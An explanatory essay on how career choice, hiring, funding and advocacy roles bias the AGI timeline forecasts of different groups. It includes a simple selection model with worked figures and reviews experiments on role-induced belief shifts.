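# Selection effects in AI timeline forecasts: how careers and public roles shape what people predict

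## What an AI timeline forecast is and why it matters who makes it

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. Officials consult such forecasts when setting policy, investors when investing, and AI companies when planning research. Most of the attention goes to AI that could do the work of human experts, but nobody has a track record of predicting when that will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, consider this the most important weakness of expert surveys. The experts know the systems, but none of their forecasts about human-level AI has reached its target date yet.

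So readers tend to judge the forecaster instead, and forecasters are not a random sample of well-informed people. Those who expect advanced AI soon often choose different jobs, investments and public roles from those who expect it late, and these choices affect whose forecasts people collect or hear. This is called a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people one observes differ from the people one wants to know about.

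### What the forecasts predict

AI timeline forecasts usually predict when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do most or all human cognitive work. Forecasters tighten this loose definition in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition used in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. Under that definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

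In its 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to mean unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes physical work, which LEAP's definition leaves out. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI for something easier to achieve, machines that can carry out most professions about as well as a typical person, so two forecast dates for HLMI may refer to different capabilities.

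Small differences in wording can shift a forecast by decades. In the latest AI Impacts survey, summarised in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the middle estimate for HLMI was 2042, but the estimate for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. The survey team does not know why the gap is so large. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, and 22% answered that it already exists. The poll is too small to be a strong measure of opinion, but it illustrates how the definition can affect the answer.

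Some forecasts don't name an event. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone will mark it. The question is fair because Benaich marks the previous year's predictions, and last time he counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

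Forecasts also differ in which event they predict. Sarma and colleagues separate the first appearance of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from measurable effects on society. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first appearance and economists the effects, so a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Anyone comparing groups first has to check that they are forecasting the same event, or they will seem to differ in outlook when they are only answering different questions.

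People with "short timelines" expect AI to match or beat human experts at most work within a few years. The meaning of "long timelines" is less settled. The AI Impacts median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the 2024 one, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner as saying at an AI conference that autumn, "Long timelines aren't what they used to be." Someone known for long timelines may now expect AGI sooner than the optimists of 2016 did.

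### How a forecast is put into numbers

A survey can ask for the year by which an event reaches a given probability, or for the probability that it happens by a given year. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes how the first AI Impacts survey did both. The survey asked researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, and for the chance of reaching it by 2026 and by 2036. The 50% year is the forecaster's median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median does not show the spread around it. Someone whose median is 2045 may still see a 10% chance of the event happening in the next three years, and for some decisions that 10% matters more than the median.

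In 2026, about 1,900 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the first general AI system at November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, which has to meet less demanding criteria, the platform's median forecast was September 2027.

To produce a single curve for a group, analysts fit a continuous probability distribution to each person's few answers and then combine the distributions. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. A group's "median" therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices.

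A forecast can also include a condition that people omit when they quote it. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. A headline would give the forecaster's date as 2050. But their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their unconditional median is later.

### Who makes the forecasts

The heads and staff of AI laboratories are the forecasters most people have heard of. They see new systems before anyone else does, and their companies raise money based on what those systems may become. Academic researchers' forecasts come mostly from surveys. These researchers have technical knowledge, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) notes that its respondents' expertise in AI research does not make them experts in forecasting its progress.

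Safety organisations, mostly nonprofits concerned that AI could cause a catastrophe, publish some of the most detailed and some of the earliest forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls them a small world, and several of their best-known forecasters know each other well.

Superforecasters are people from outside AI with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. But 300 days is much shorter than the decades that many AI forecasts cover.

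Finally, there are prediction markets, where people bet, and platforms like Metaculus, which pool forecasts without requiring a bet. Sarma and colleagues see problems with both. Questions need checkable criteria, which narrows what is being forecast and probably makes the predicted date earlier. In a market, a bet on a distant event ties up money for years, so few people trade, and someone with a stake in AI companies could push the price.

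Forecasts differ by decades. Early in 2026, some laboratory leaders expected AGI within one to four years. The Metaculus median is 2030. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for HLMI, and LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI if it comes before 2100.

These differences partly reflect different definitions and dates, not just disagreement. The AI Impacts answers date from December 2024, before much of the recent progress. Forecasts also vary widely within each group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing where a forecaster works therefore leaves a good deal unexplained. But the gap between groups still needs explaining, because the vast majority of the panel's forecasts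 fell far short of what laboratory leaders were warning about.

### Why groups differ

Suppose someone stands in the lobby of a gym and asks members whether exercise is pleasant. Most will say yes, partly because people who hate exercise seldom join gyms. Members who have paid for the whole year would also like to believe the money was well spent, and a trainer employed by the gym has even more reason to say yes. But members also exercise a lot, and they may have learned something that people who never tried it don't know, such as that it gets easier after the first month. You can't tell from the answer alone which of these produced it. Asking people who cancelled their memberships wouldn't solve the problem, because they selected themselves too.

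Groups of AI forecasters can differ for the same three reasons. Self-selection happens when people enter or leave a field, an employer or a public role because of what they already believe. A role effect happens when a job, a financial stake or an audience changes what a person believes or says. Expertise is knowledge that makes a person's forecasts more accurate. Only expertise is a reason to trust a group more.

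AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that self-selection would tend to make AI experts' forecasts earlier. A person's timeline depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and within it those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. Their forecasts should therefore be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts. In a collection of public predictions, the median forecast from people working on AGI was about two decades earlier than that from other AI researchers. Self-selection could explain this gap, but so could AGI researchers knowing something the others didn't, and AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out. The argument applies to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, and much less to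 calculations whose steps an outsider can check.

Superforecasters' timelines also differ for reasons that are hard to separate. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, compares two groups. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful superforecasters who had engaged much more deeply with AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Studying AI may have taught Samotsvety's members that progress would be fast, or people who already suspected this may have been more likely to study it. ChatGPT was also released between the two forecasts, which makes them harder to compare.

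Role effects are harder to see from outside, though forecasters sometimes point them out. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes a series of interviews with laboratory insiders in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. A role can also create pressure toward later dates. An academic who has built a reputation on doubting the industry's promises risks that reputation by coming to accept them.

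A self-selected group may still be right. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders, who have perhaps the most obvious reasons to talk up AI, were slightly too optimistic. A group could be right about 18 months of progress and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. But a reader who had dismissed the company leaders' forecasts as hype would have had a less accurate view of how AI would progress over those 18 months.

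### Where selection happens

Selection can happen when people enter the field, when they speak in public, and when they answer a survey.

The AI Impacts argument covers why people enter AI work, and people leave for similar reasons. Jeffrey Ladish, who appears in the same interview series, left the AI company Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Neel Nanda has stayed at Google DeepMind, but says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risks. A poll of a laboratory's current staff would include people like Nanda but miss those who left, as Ladish did.

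Only some of the people in a field speak publicly. Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the interviews, acknowledges that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Journalists then select from the people who speak publicly. Mother Jones opens by quoting some of the "most alarmed and influential voices" in AI safety, including one who sees a reasonable chance of disaster within six months. It then adds that most of that community thinks such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

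Surveys don't depend on who gets public attention, because they invite everyone on a list, but the choice of list and the low response rate can still bias the results. For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. Its team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in such venues. If company researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, under-representing them makes the survey's date too late. AI Impacts also argues that selection in who enters the field makes the date too early. These two errors may differ in size, so they can't be assumed to cancel out.

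### From belief to published forecast

People's beliefs about AI influence which careers they choose. Their careers then influence those beliefs through what they learn at work and what their jobs reward. Both affect whether they publish a forecast and what it predicts.

Suppose a physicist expects AGI within five years and joins an AI laboratory for that reason. There the physicist sees unreleased models, works with people who made the same choice, and owns shares in the company. Another physicist, who thinks AGI is fifty years off, stays at a university, sees none of those models, and becomes known as a sceptic whom journalists call for balance. Three years later, a journalist asks each of them for a date. Both may answer sincerely, but the journalist can't tell from either date how much of it came from what the physicist believed at the start and how much from what the job later taught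 or rewarded.

Someone who meets a forecast, or a survey of forecasts, can put these questions to it in turn:

1. What event does it name, and is the number a median, a probability by a date, or just a date?
2. Who belongs to the group, and did they join it because of what they already expected?
3. Who pays the forecaster, and who is listening?
4. Do the forecaster's savings, career and bets fit the stated date?
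5. If somebody offers the actions of believers as evidence for the forecast, do those actions add anything to the beliefs behind them?
6. If it comes from a survey, whom did the organisers invite, and who answered?
7. What does the group know that others don't, and how have its earlier forecasts turned out?
8. Can anyone correct the number for the people who are missing, and how far does it move?
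9. How much should the forecast count after all that, and is it more likely to be too early or too late?

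## How sorting by belief shifts a group's average forecast

A group of forecasters can give dates that are too early or too late even if every member is honest and knows the subject well. This can happen simply because people joined the group partly based on what they already expected.

AI Impacts argues that optimism draws people into AI and then, within the field, into AGI work. AGI researchers have therefore been selected for optimism twice, regardless of whether that optimism was justified.

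Sorting by belief can shift a group's average forecast even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose a thousand students each estimate how soon AI will matter, and their errors are random, so that as many guess too early as too late. The students who guessed too early are more likely to go into AI, and those who guessed too late are more likely to go into chemistry or law. The errors cancel out across all thousand students, but those who chose AI will tend to have guessed too early. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen shows more generally that when people try to pick the action most likely to succeed, they are more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them.

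### Sorting matters when some groups forecast more often

AI Impacts adds the qualification that sorting does not cause bias by itself. Suppose a hundred informed people have opinions about AGI, the ten most optimistic go to work on it, and someone collects all hundred forecasts. The average is the same as it would have been if those ten had done something else. It becomes too early only if the ten optimists supply more than a tenth of the forecasts.

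AGI researchers supply far more than their share of forecasts. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular. AI Impacts also counted individual public statements made since 2000, using a dataset from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Of 41 statements, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. This count includes only people who made a public statement, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that people who expect AGI later are less likely to volunteer a date.

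These counts are from well before ChatGPT. Economists, superforecasters and members of the public now answer questions about AI much more often, so researchers' share of the total has probably fallen. Researchers also know more than other people, which is a good reason to ask them more often. But averaging whatever forecasts turn up weights each group by how often its members are asked and how readily they answer, and there is no reason to think those weights are right.

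### A model of entry

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose everyone who knows enough about AI to give an informed forecast estimates how many years away AGI is. Answers to this kind of question bunch together at the early end and spread out at the late end, so the model uses their logarithms, which make the difference between 5 and 10 years count as much as the difference between 50 and 100. The model assumes that these logarithms follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

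We also give each person a score for how inclined they are to enter the field. The score reflects everything that affects the decision, including talent, salary and where they want to live. It also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The share p of people with the highest scores enter. The correlation between expecting AGI early and having a high score is r. The entrants would be exactly the people with the earliest dates if r were 1, and people's dates would be unrelated to their decision if r were 0.

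The entrants' average score is

λ = φ(z) / p

where z is the cut-off that leaves a share p above it, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. Only part of this high score reflects early belief, and r determines how large that part is. The entrants' mean log forecast is therefore

μ − rσλ

Suppose the typical informed answer is 30 years, σ is 0.8, r is 0.5, and 10% of people enter. That σ means about two-thirds of informed people give answers between 13 and 67 years, a range that is wide but not absurd for this subject. The cut-off for the top 10% is z = 1.28, where the bell curve's height is 0.1755, so λ is 1.755. Animal breeders use λ to calculate how far the parents they choose differ from the rest of the herd, and *9.5.1 Appendix*, a reference table on the Dutch agricultural knowledge site Groen Kennisnet, gives the same figure when a tenth of the animals are selected.

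The shift is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.755, or 0.702. Subtracting 0.702 from the logarithm of a forecast multiplies the forecast by about 0.5. So even with only a moderate correlation, the entrants' typical forecast for AGI is about 15 years, half that of informed people in general. The typical forecast here is the geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back to years.

The average forecast of the people who did not enter has hardly moved. The two groups together must still average 30 years, so a shift of 0.078 among the 90% who did not enter offsets a shift of 0.702 in the other direction among the 10% who did. That puts the non-entrants at about 32 years. Most of the distortion is therefore in the small group. AI Impacts uses the same reasoning to attribute most of the gap between AGI researchers and others to the AGI researchers, although it accepts that some of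 the gap comes from the others being too pessimistic.

Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Share who enter | Correlation (r) | Entrants' typical forecast | Everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10% | 0.2 | 23 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 0.5 | 15 years | 32 years |
| 1% | 0.5 | 10 years | 30 years |
| 50% | 0.5 | 22 years | 41 years |

When half of the people enter the field, the two groups' forecasts shift equally far on a logarithmic scale, so it no longer makes sense to treat one group as normal and the other as biased. The 1% row can represent AI Impacts' second round of sorting. If one in ten AI researchers goes on to AGI work, and the same inclinations that brought them into AI determine who does, then AGI researchers are the top 1% of the original population and typically expect AGI in 10 years.

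In the first row, r is 0 and the group's average doesn't shift. A field could admit one applicant in a thousand and still have an unbiased average, provided that whatever got people in was unrelated to their timelines. *The Heckman Sample Selection Model* gives the more general formula, based on work the economist James Heckman published in 1979, and its correction also disappears when the correlation is zero. A critic of a group's forecast therefore has to show that entry depended on belief, not just that the group is small or elite.

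In the model, a collection's typical answer depends on the share of its forecasts that entrants supply. It is 30 years if they supply 10%, which is their share of the population, and about 17 years if they supply 80%.

Sorting also makes the entrants agree more. In the main example, the standard deviation of their forecasts falls from 0.8 to about 0.71, and only about one in six expects to wait more than 30 years, compared with half of all informed people. In the model, this agreement comes entirely from who chose to enter the field, but a visitor who found that nearly everyone there expected AGI within 30 years might think the evidence had produced the consensus.

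I would not put much weight on 15 years in particular, since r = 0.5 and σ = 0.8 are assumptions and not measurements.

The 30-year figure is what informed people would typically forecast if nobody had sorted them, but it could also be wrong. If informed people tend to expect AGI too late, as most groups did when forecasting recent AI progress, the entrants' average could be more accurate than the 30-year figure.

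### Hiring, grants and departures

The model assumes people sort themselves only once, when they choose a field, but employers and funders then choose among them, and some of them leave.

Proposing to build AGI put most researchers off in the 2010s. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recalls in Fortune (2025) that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. Altman came to see this as an advantage in recruiting. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), he says the company's pitch was simply to come and build AGI, which was so heretical that "you filter out 99% of the world". He believes that the remaining 1% were the talented and original thinkers. They may well have been, but the pitch also selected for people who did not find the idea of building AGI ridiculous.

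Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive, and about its risks, to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". He wanted to know how comfortable they were thinking beyond the current state of the art. But an applicant who thought the idea was silly could lose interest at that point, without Legg rejecting them.

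Economic theory suggests that sorting by belief is normal in organisations whose leaders have strong views. *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2005) shows that a manager with strong beliefs about what to do attracts employees with similar beliefs. Van den Steen's working paper on the origin of shared beliefs explains that when success depends on making the right decisions, people prefer colleagues who share their assumptions because they expect them to decide correctly. The published version, *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010), adds that shared beliefs can survive turnover and are stronger among the more important employees. These are mathematical models of firms in general, not studies of AI companies. If the models apply to AI companies, the senior staff whom journalists quote will be more strongly selected for their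 beliefs than junior staff.

Grants can have the same effect outside companies. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, fund and carry out a lot of AI safety work. On the movement's forum, one critic argues that the field attracts people who feel that AGI is close and dangerous. According to the critic, some of them become senior and set the research agenda, grants go to projects that fit it, and newcomers absorb the same outlook before becoming senior in turn. The critic also complains that people who share this outlook tend to assume that anyone who disagrees has not engaged with the arguments. If so, they won't treat disagreement as a sign that the group may be wrong.

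The criticism rests on the critic's impressions from several years around the field, not on data about who received grants. Another forum user replied that the wider AI safety community is more cautious and worries about many other problems, and the critic agreed that the description fitted only the effective altruist part of it. A funder who thinks AGI may be near has good reason to pay for work that would be useful in that case, even if the funder is unsure about the date. But the number of people who receive these grants is not independent evidence that AGI is near.

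Departures can shift a group's average forecast even if no one changes their mind. Suppose five members of a ten-person team expect AGI in 5 years and the other five expect it in 20. The geometric mean of their forecasts is 10 years. If three of the members who expect 20 years lose interest and leave, the mean falls to a little over 7. A newspaper that polled the team before and after could mistakenly report that its experts had become more worried.

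Forecasting organisations face this problem when they hire. One former employee of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and has put AGI 30 to 40 years away. Some effective altruists dislike seeing forecasters leave to speed up the technology they were studying, and forum users argued over whether such an organisation should take this into account when hiring. If it hired only people committed to short timelines and high risk, its forecasts would mostly repeat the beliefs it had hired for. One proposed compromise was to accept any view about timelines but set strict rules about conflicts of interest. This is better than screening for beliefs, but it could still select for them, because people who think AGI is distant may see little point in the rules and apply elsewhere.

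This sorting makes forecasts less independent. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. They also note that optimistic forecasts attract talent and funding, so a forecast can help bring in more people who believe it. Ten forecasts from such a network provide less information than ten from people who have never met, and averaging them does not remove an error they all share.

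### Sceptics sort themselves too

The sorting described so far has made forecasts earlier, but people who expect AGI late also make choices that affect who gets surveyed. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away, or that the concept is confused, has little reason to spend a career working out when it will arrive, and is unlikely to be present where people collect forecasts. A researcher who worries about the harms of present-day AI and doubts that AGI is close will often describe their work as AI ethics rather than AI safety, and so won't be surveyed at a summit of AI safety leaders.

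Some sceptics refuse to answer forecasting surveys. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* quotes a conference keynote speaker who "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. The survey team worried that its results were missing people like this, so it pressed a random selection of non-respondents to answer. It left out the group recruited from AGI conferences, because that group already seemed biased in the opposite direction. Only three more people replied, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. Their dates were not especially late, but the most determined sceptics presumably kept refusing.

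*Futures with Digital Minds* offers a hint that people notice this kind of absence.

 

This 2025 survey asked experts to forecast digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, and to guess how their peers would answer. The AI research and policy experts guessed, on average, that their group's median would be a 32% chance of digital minds by 2040, but the actual median was 50%. The survey may have attracted people with unusually short timelines, while participants based their guesses on the whole field. Or short timelines may be more common than they seem, because people keep quiet about them at work. One participant mentioned self-selection as a reason to expect higher estimates from specialists in digital minds. Because the question was about subjective experience and not ability, the results are weak evidence about AGI dates, but the same two explanations could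 apply whenever a group of AI experts expects something sooner than its members thought it would.

When sceptics stay away from a group, its forecasts become earlier, and when sceptics form their own group, its forecasts are later. Suppose 10% of informed people become public critics of AI hype, and that expecting AGI late correlates with becoming a critic as strongly as expecting it early did with entering the field. The critics' typical forecast would be about 60 years. A journalist who interviewed one AGI researcher and one critic would hear 15 years and 60 years, and might conclude that informed opinion was split into two camps, when most informed people expected AGI in around 30 years. Taking the middle of the two forecasts would be roughly right here only because the example assumes equally strong sorting on both sides.

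Professional forecasters may be selected toward late dates, because those who study AI and become alarmed may leave general forecasting to work on AI safety. Those who remain are then disproportionately people who studied the question and were not alarmed, or who never studied it closely. Effective altruists have made this point in reply to the claim that safety researchers' fears are just a selection effect. If this is right, superforecasters are not a neutral standard for measuring other people's bias. It is unclear how many forecasters have made this move, and a few departures from a large group would not shift its average much.

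One can easily invent a selection story for any group, or a story that points the opposite way. For example, one could say that safety researchers chose their field because they were worried about AI, and that AI developers chose theirs because they weren't. The same kind of story could be told about experts on nuclear war or climate change. Such a story gives the direction of a possible bias, but estimating its size requires measurements of p, r and σ, which a plausible story doesn't provide.

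### When shared evidence washes the effect out

Strong evidence that everyone sees and interprets in the same way will eventually outweigh the differences in opinion that people bring into a field. Suppose entrants typically expect AGI in 15 years and non-entrants in 32, and then both groups see new evidence that points to 10 years. If everyone gives the new evidence the same weight as their old opinion, the entrants move to about 12 years and the non-entrants to about 18. If everyone gives it nine times the weight, they move to about 10 and 11, and who chose which career hardly matters any longer.

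Each part of that condition can fail. The evidence may not be shared, since laboratory staff see unreleased models that outsiders don't. People may also count their colleagues' opinions as further evidence, although those colleagues were selected in the same way and are reacting to the same results. Sorting also continues as people learn. If those who come to expect AGI later keep leaving, and those who come to expect it sooner keep arriving, this turnover offsets the effect of the evidence and the gap remains.

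Differences in how people interpret the evidence are probably the hardest obstacle to overcome. When an AI system does very well on a difficult test, one researcher sees progress toward AGI, while another thinks the system has just learned to pass that test. More results of the same kind can leave both more confident in their original view. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They also describe the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion. That disagreement was about risk, which involves more than dates, but it suggests that people's starting points still matter after they have seen each other's arguments.

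The disagreement among colleagues is also evidence against the strongest claims about hiring. If laboratories and research groups selected people for a single view, their staff would disagree less.

Sorting by belief can also affect explicit calculations, though they are less exposed to it than personal judgements. Some well-known models estimate when AI developers will have enough computing power to match the human brain. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, so a modeller has to choose a value, and an optimist and a pessimist can choose different ones without either making an arithmetic error. Publishing the calculation at least lets readers try another value and see how far the date moves.

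Forecasts have responded to evidence. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and the Metaculus median moved by nearly four decades between 2020 and early 2026. If only early belief and career choice mattered, groups that had sorted themselves so differently would not have moved in the same direction. But groups can move in the same direction without converging. If entrants go from 15 years to 7.5 and non-entrants from 32 to 16, the gap in years halves, but non-entrants still expect to wait about twice as long as entrants, so the effect of sorting in the model is exactly as strong as before.

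## How a job, a funder or an audience shapes a forecast

Sorting can shift a group's average forecast without anyone changing their mind, but people may also change what they predict after they join. Suppose a researcher who expects AGI in 20 years takes a job at an AI company, and a year later tells a journalist that AGI is ten years away. The researcher may have come to believe this, or may still privately expect 20 years and say ten because the company's investors like to hear it.

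If forecasters are misstating their beliefs, an anonymous survey should help, and so should paying them for accuracy. Neither will help much if their job has changed what they believe, because they are already answering honestly.

It is hard to show that a job changes what people believe about AI. They may have held the belief before they took the job, or learned something there that would have convinced anyone. Researchers can rule out both explanations by assigning people to roles at random and giving everyone the same evidence. Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment with jobs at AI companies, but several teams have run it with roles in lawsuits and debates.

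### Experiments that assign a side at random

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The economist David Autor describes the design in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). In each pair of participants, one played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both knew they had read the same 27 pages of testimony. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material. The award was $30,560, and a guess within $5,000 of it earned a small bonus.

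Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. Knowing their side in advance widened the gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses by about $25,500 (0.93 standard deviations), and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement by about $26,000 (1.09 standard deviations). These figures come from *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which reviews the earlier experiments. It also reports that a later replication found effects of only 0.39 and 0.65, so the original numbers are probably too high.

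The experimenters had expected the order to matter because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate. If the same is true of AI, someone who studied the evidence before taking a job in the field should be less biased by the job than someone who first saw it at work. Forecasts that people made before they had their current job are therefore worth looking for.

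The plaintiffs and defendants had money at stake, but people can also become biased just by arguing for a side. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court case about insider trading. Students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or play a justice. In most semesters, they learned their roles less than an hour before predicting who would win the real case. Over 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who had argued against it. The justices were in between.

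Practising lawyers' predictions also favour their own clients, but as Spamann notes, lawyers have some choice over which side they work for. The same problem arises with AI researchers. Random assignment removes it, but doesn't show which group is wrong. When two groups with the same evidence give different probabilities, at least one must be mistaken, and both may be.

Law students in a classroom may not take the task very seriously. Schwardmann and his co-authors therefore went to four international debating competitions, where skilled debaters were trying hard to win. The organisers assign each team at random to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the EU's freedom of movement. Teams then have 15 minutes to prepare, without doing research. The experimenters surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries and paid them for accurate answers.

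Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group thought facts that helped its side were about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than the other group did. Each group also gave its own side about a 6-point higher chance of winning most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms than the other group gave it. This question left out their own debate, so they weren't just expressing confidence in their own skill.

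Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly shrink or widen these gaps. At the two online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again on the second day, and the gap was still about 80% as large as straight after the debates. They also raised the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros, with no clear effect. A larger prize should have made the debaters more honest if they had been misreporting their beliefs, so they seem to have believed what they said.

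More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts but were just as overconfident in their side's case. The shift in belief had little effect on donations. When debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion, their assigned side made no clear difference before the debate and only a small one afterwards.

### How large a role effect could be

The two sides in the debate study differed by 0.26 standard deviations in factual beliefs and 0.23 in confidence. The seven laboratory studies in the review averaged 0.87. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from publication bias and from laboratory researchers' tendency to choose topics that produce large effects.

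We can roughly estimate the effect on AI timelines by assuming the spread of opinion from the model of entry, where the typical informed forecast was 30 years and the standard deviation of the logarithms was 0.8. A gap of 0.26 standard deviations is then 0.26 × 0.8, or 0.21, on the log scale, which makes one side's typical forecast about 1.23 times the other's. People whose role was to argue for early AGI would typically expect it in 27 years, and those whose role was to argue for late AGI would expect it in 33. With the laboratory average gap of 0.87 standard deviations, the two forecasts would be 21 and 42 years.

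In the main example of sorting, entrants expected AGI in 15 years and everyone else in 32. A role effect as large as the one in the debates would therefore matter much less than sorting, but one as large as the laboratory average would matter almost as much. The comparison is rough because nobody knows whether effects on estimates of court awards and facts about the EU carry over to AGI dates.

Real jobs also differ from these experiments in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Someone who argues for the same conclusion every week for years may become more convinced than someone who does so for an hour. But most employees of AI companies don't have to argue that AGI is near, and an engineer who spends the day fixing failures may see more reasons for doubt than an outsider. The experiments probably apply best to people whose work involves persuading others, such as chief executives,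 fundraisers, campaigners and well-known critics.

Part of the reason is that people think harder about one side of the argument. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters came up with more arguments for their own side, and that this partly explained the bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who tells a client that her firm can help it succeed. The reasons she gave are likely to come to mind more easily when she later reports on whether the client will survive. Grant applications could work the same way. An applicant who spends two weeks explaining why a project is urgent gets practice at thinking of reasons AGI might come soon, even if the funder never asked for a date.

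Believing your own argument may also help you persuade others. Debaters who happened to believe the facts that favoured their assigned side got higher scores. If investors respond as the debate judges did, a founder who sincerely expects AGI soon will raise more money than one who is pretending.

Telling people about the bias does not seem to be enough to correct it. In two of the semesters, half of Spamann's students saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect. In an earlier experiment with the motorcycle case, participants who learned about the bias expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune themselves.

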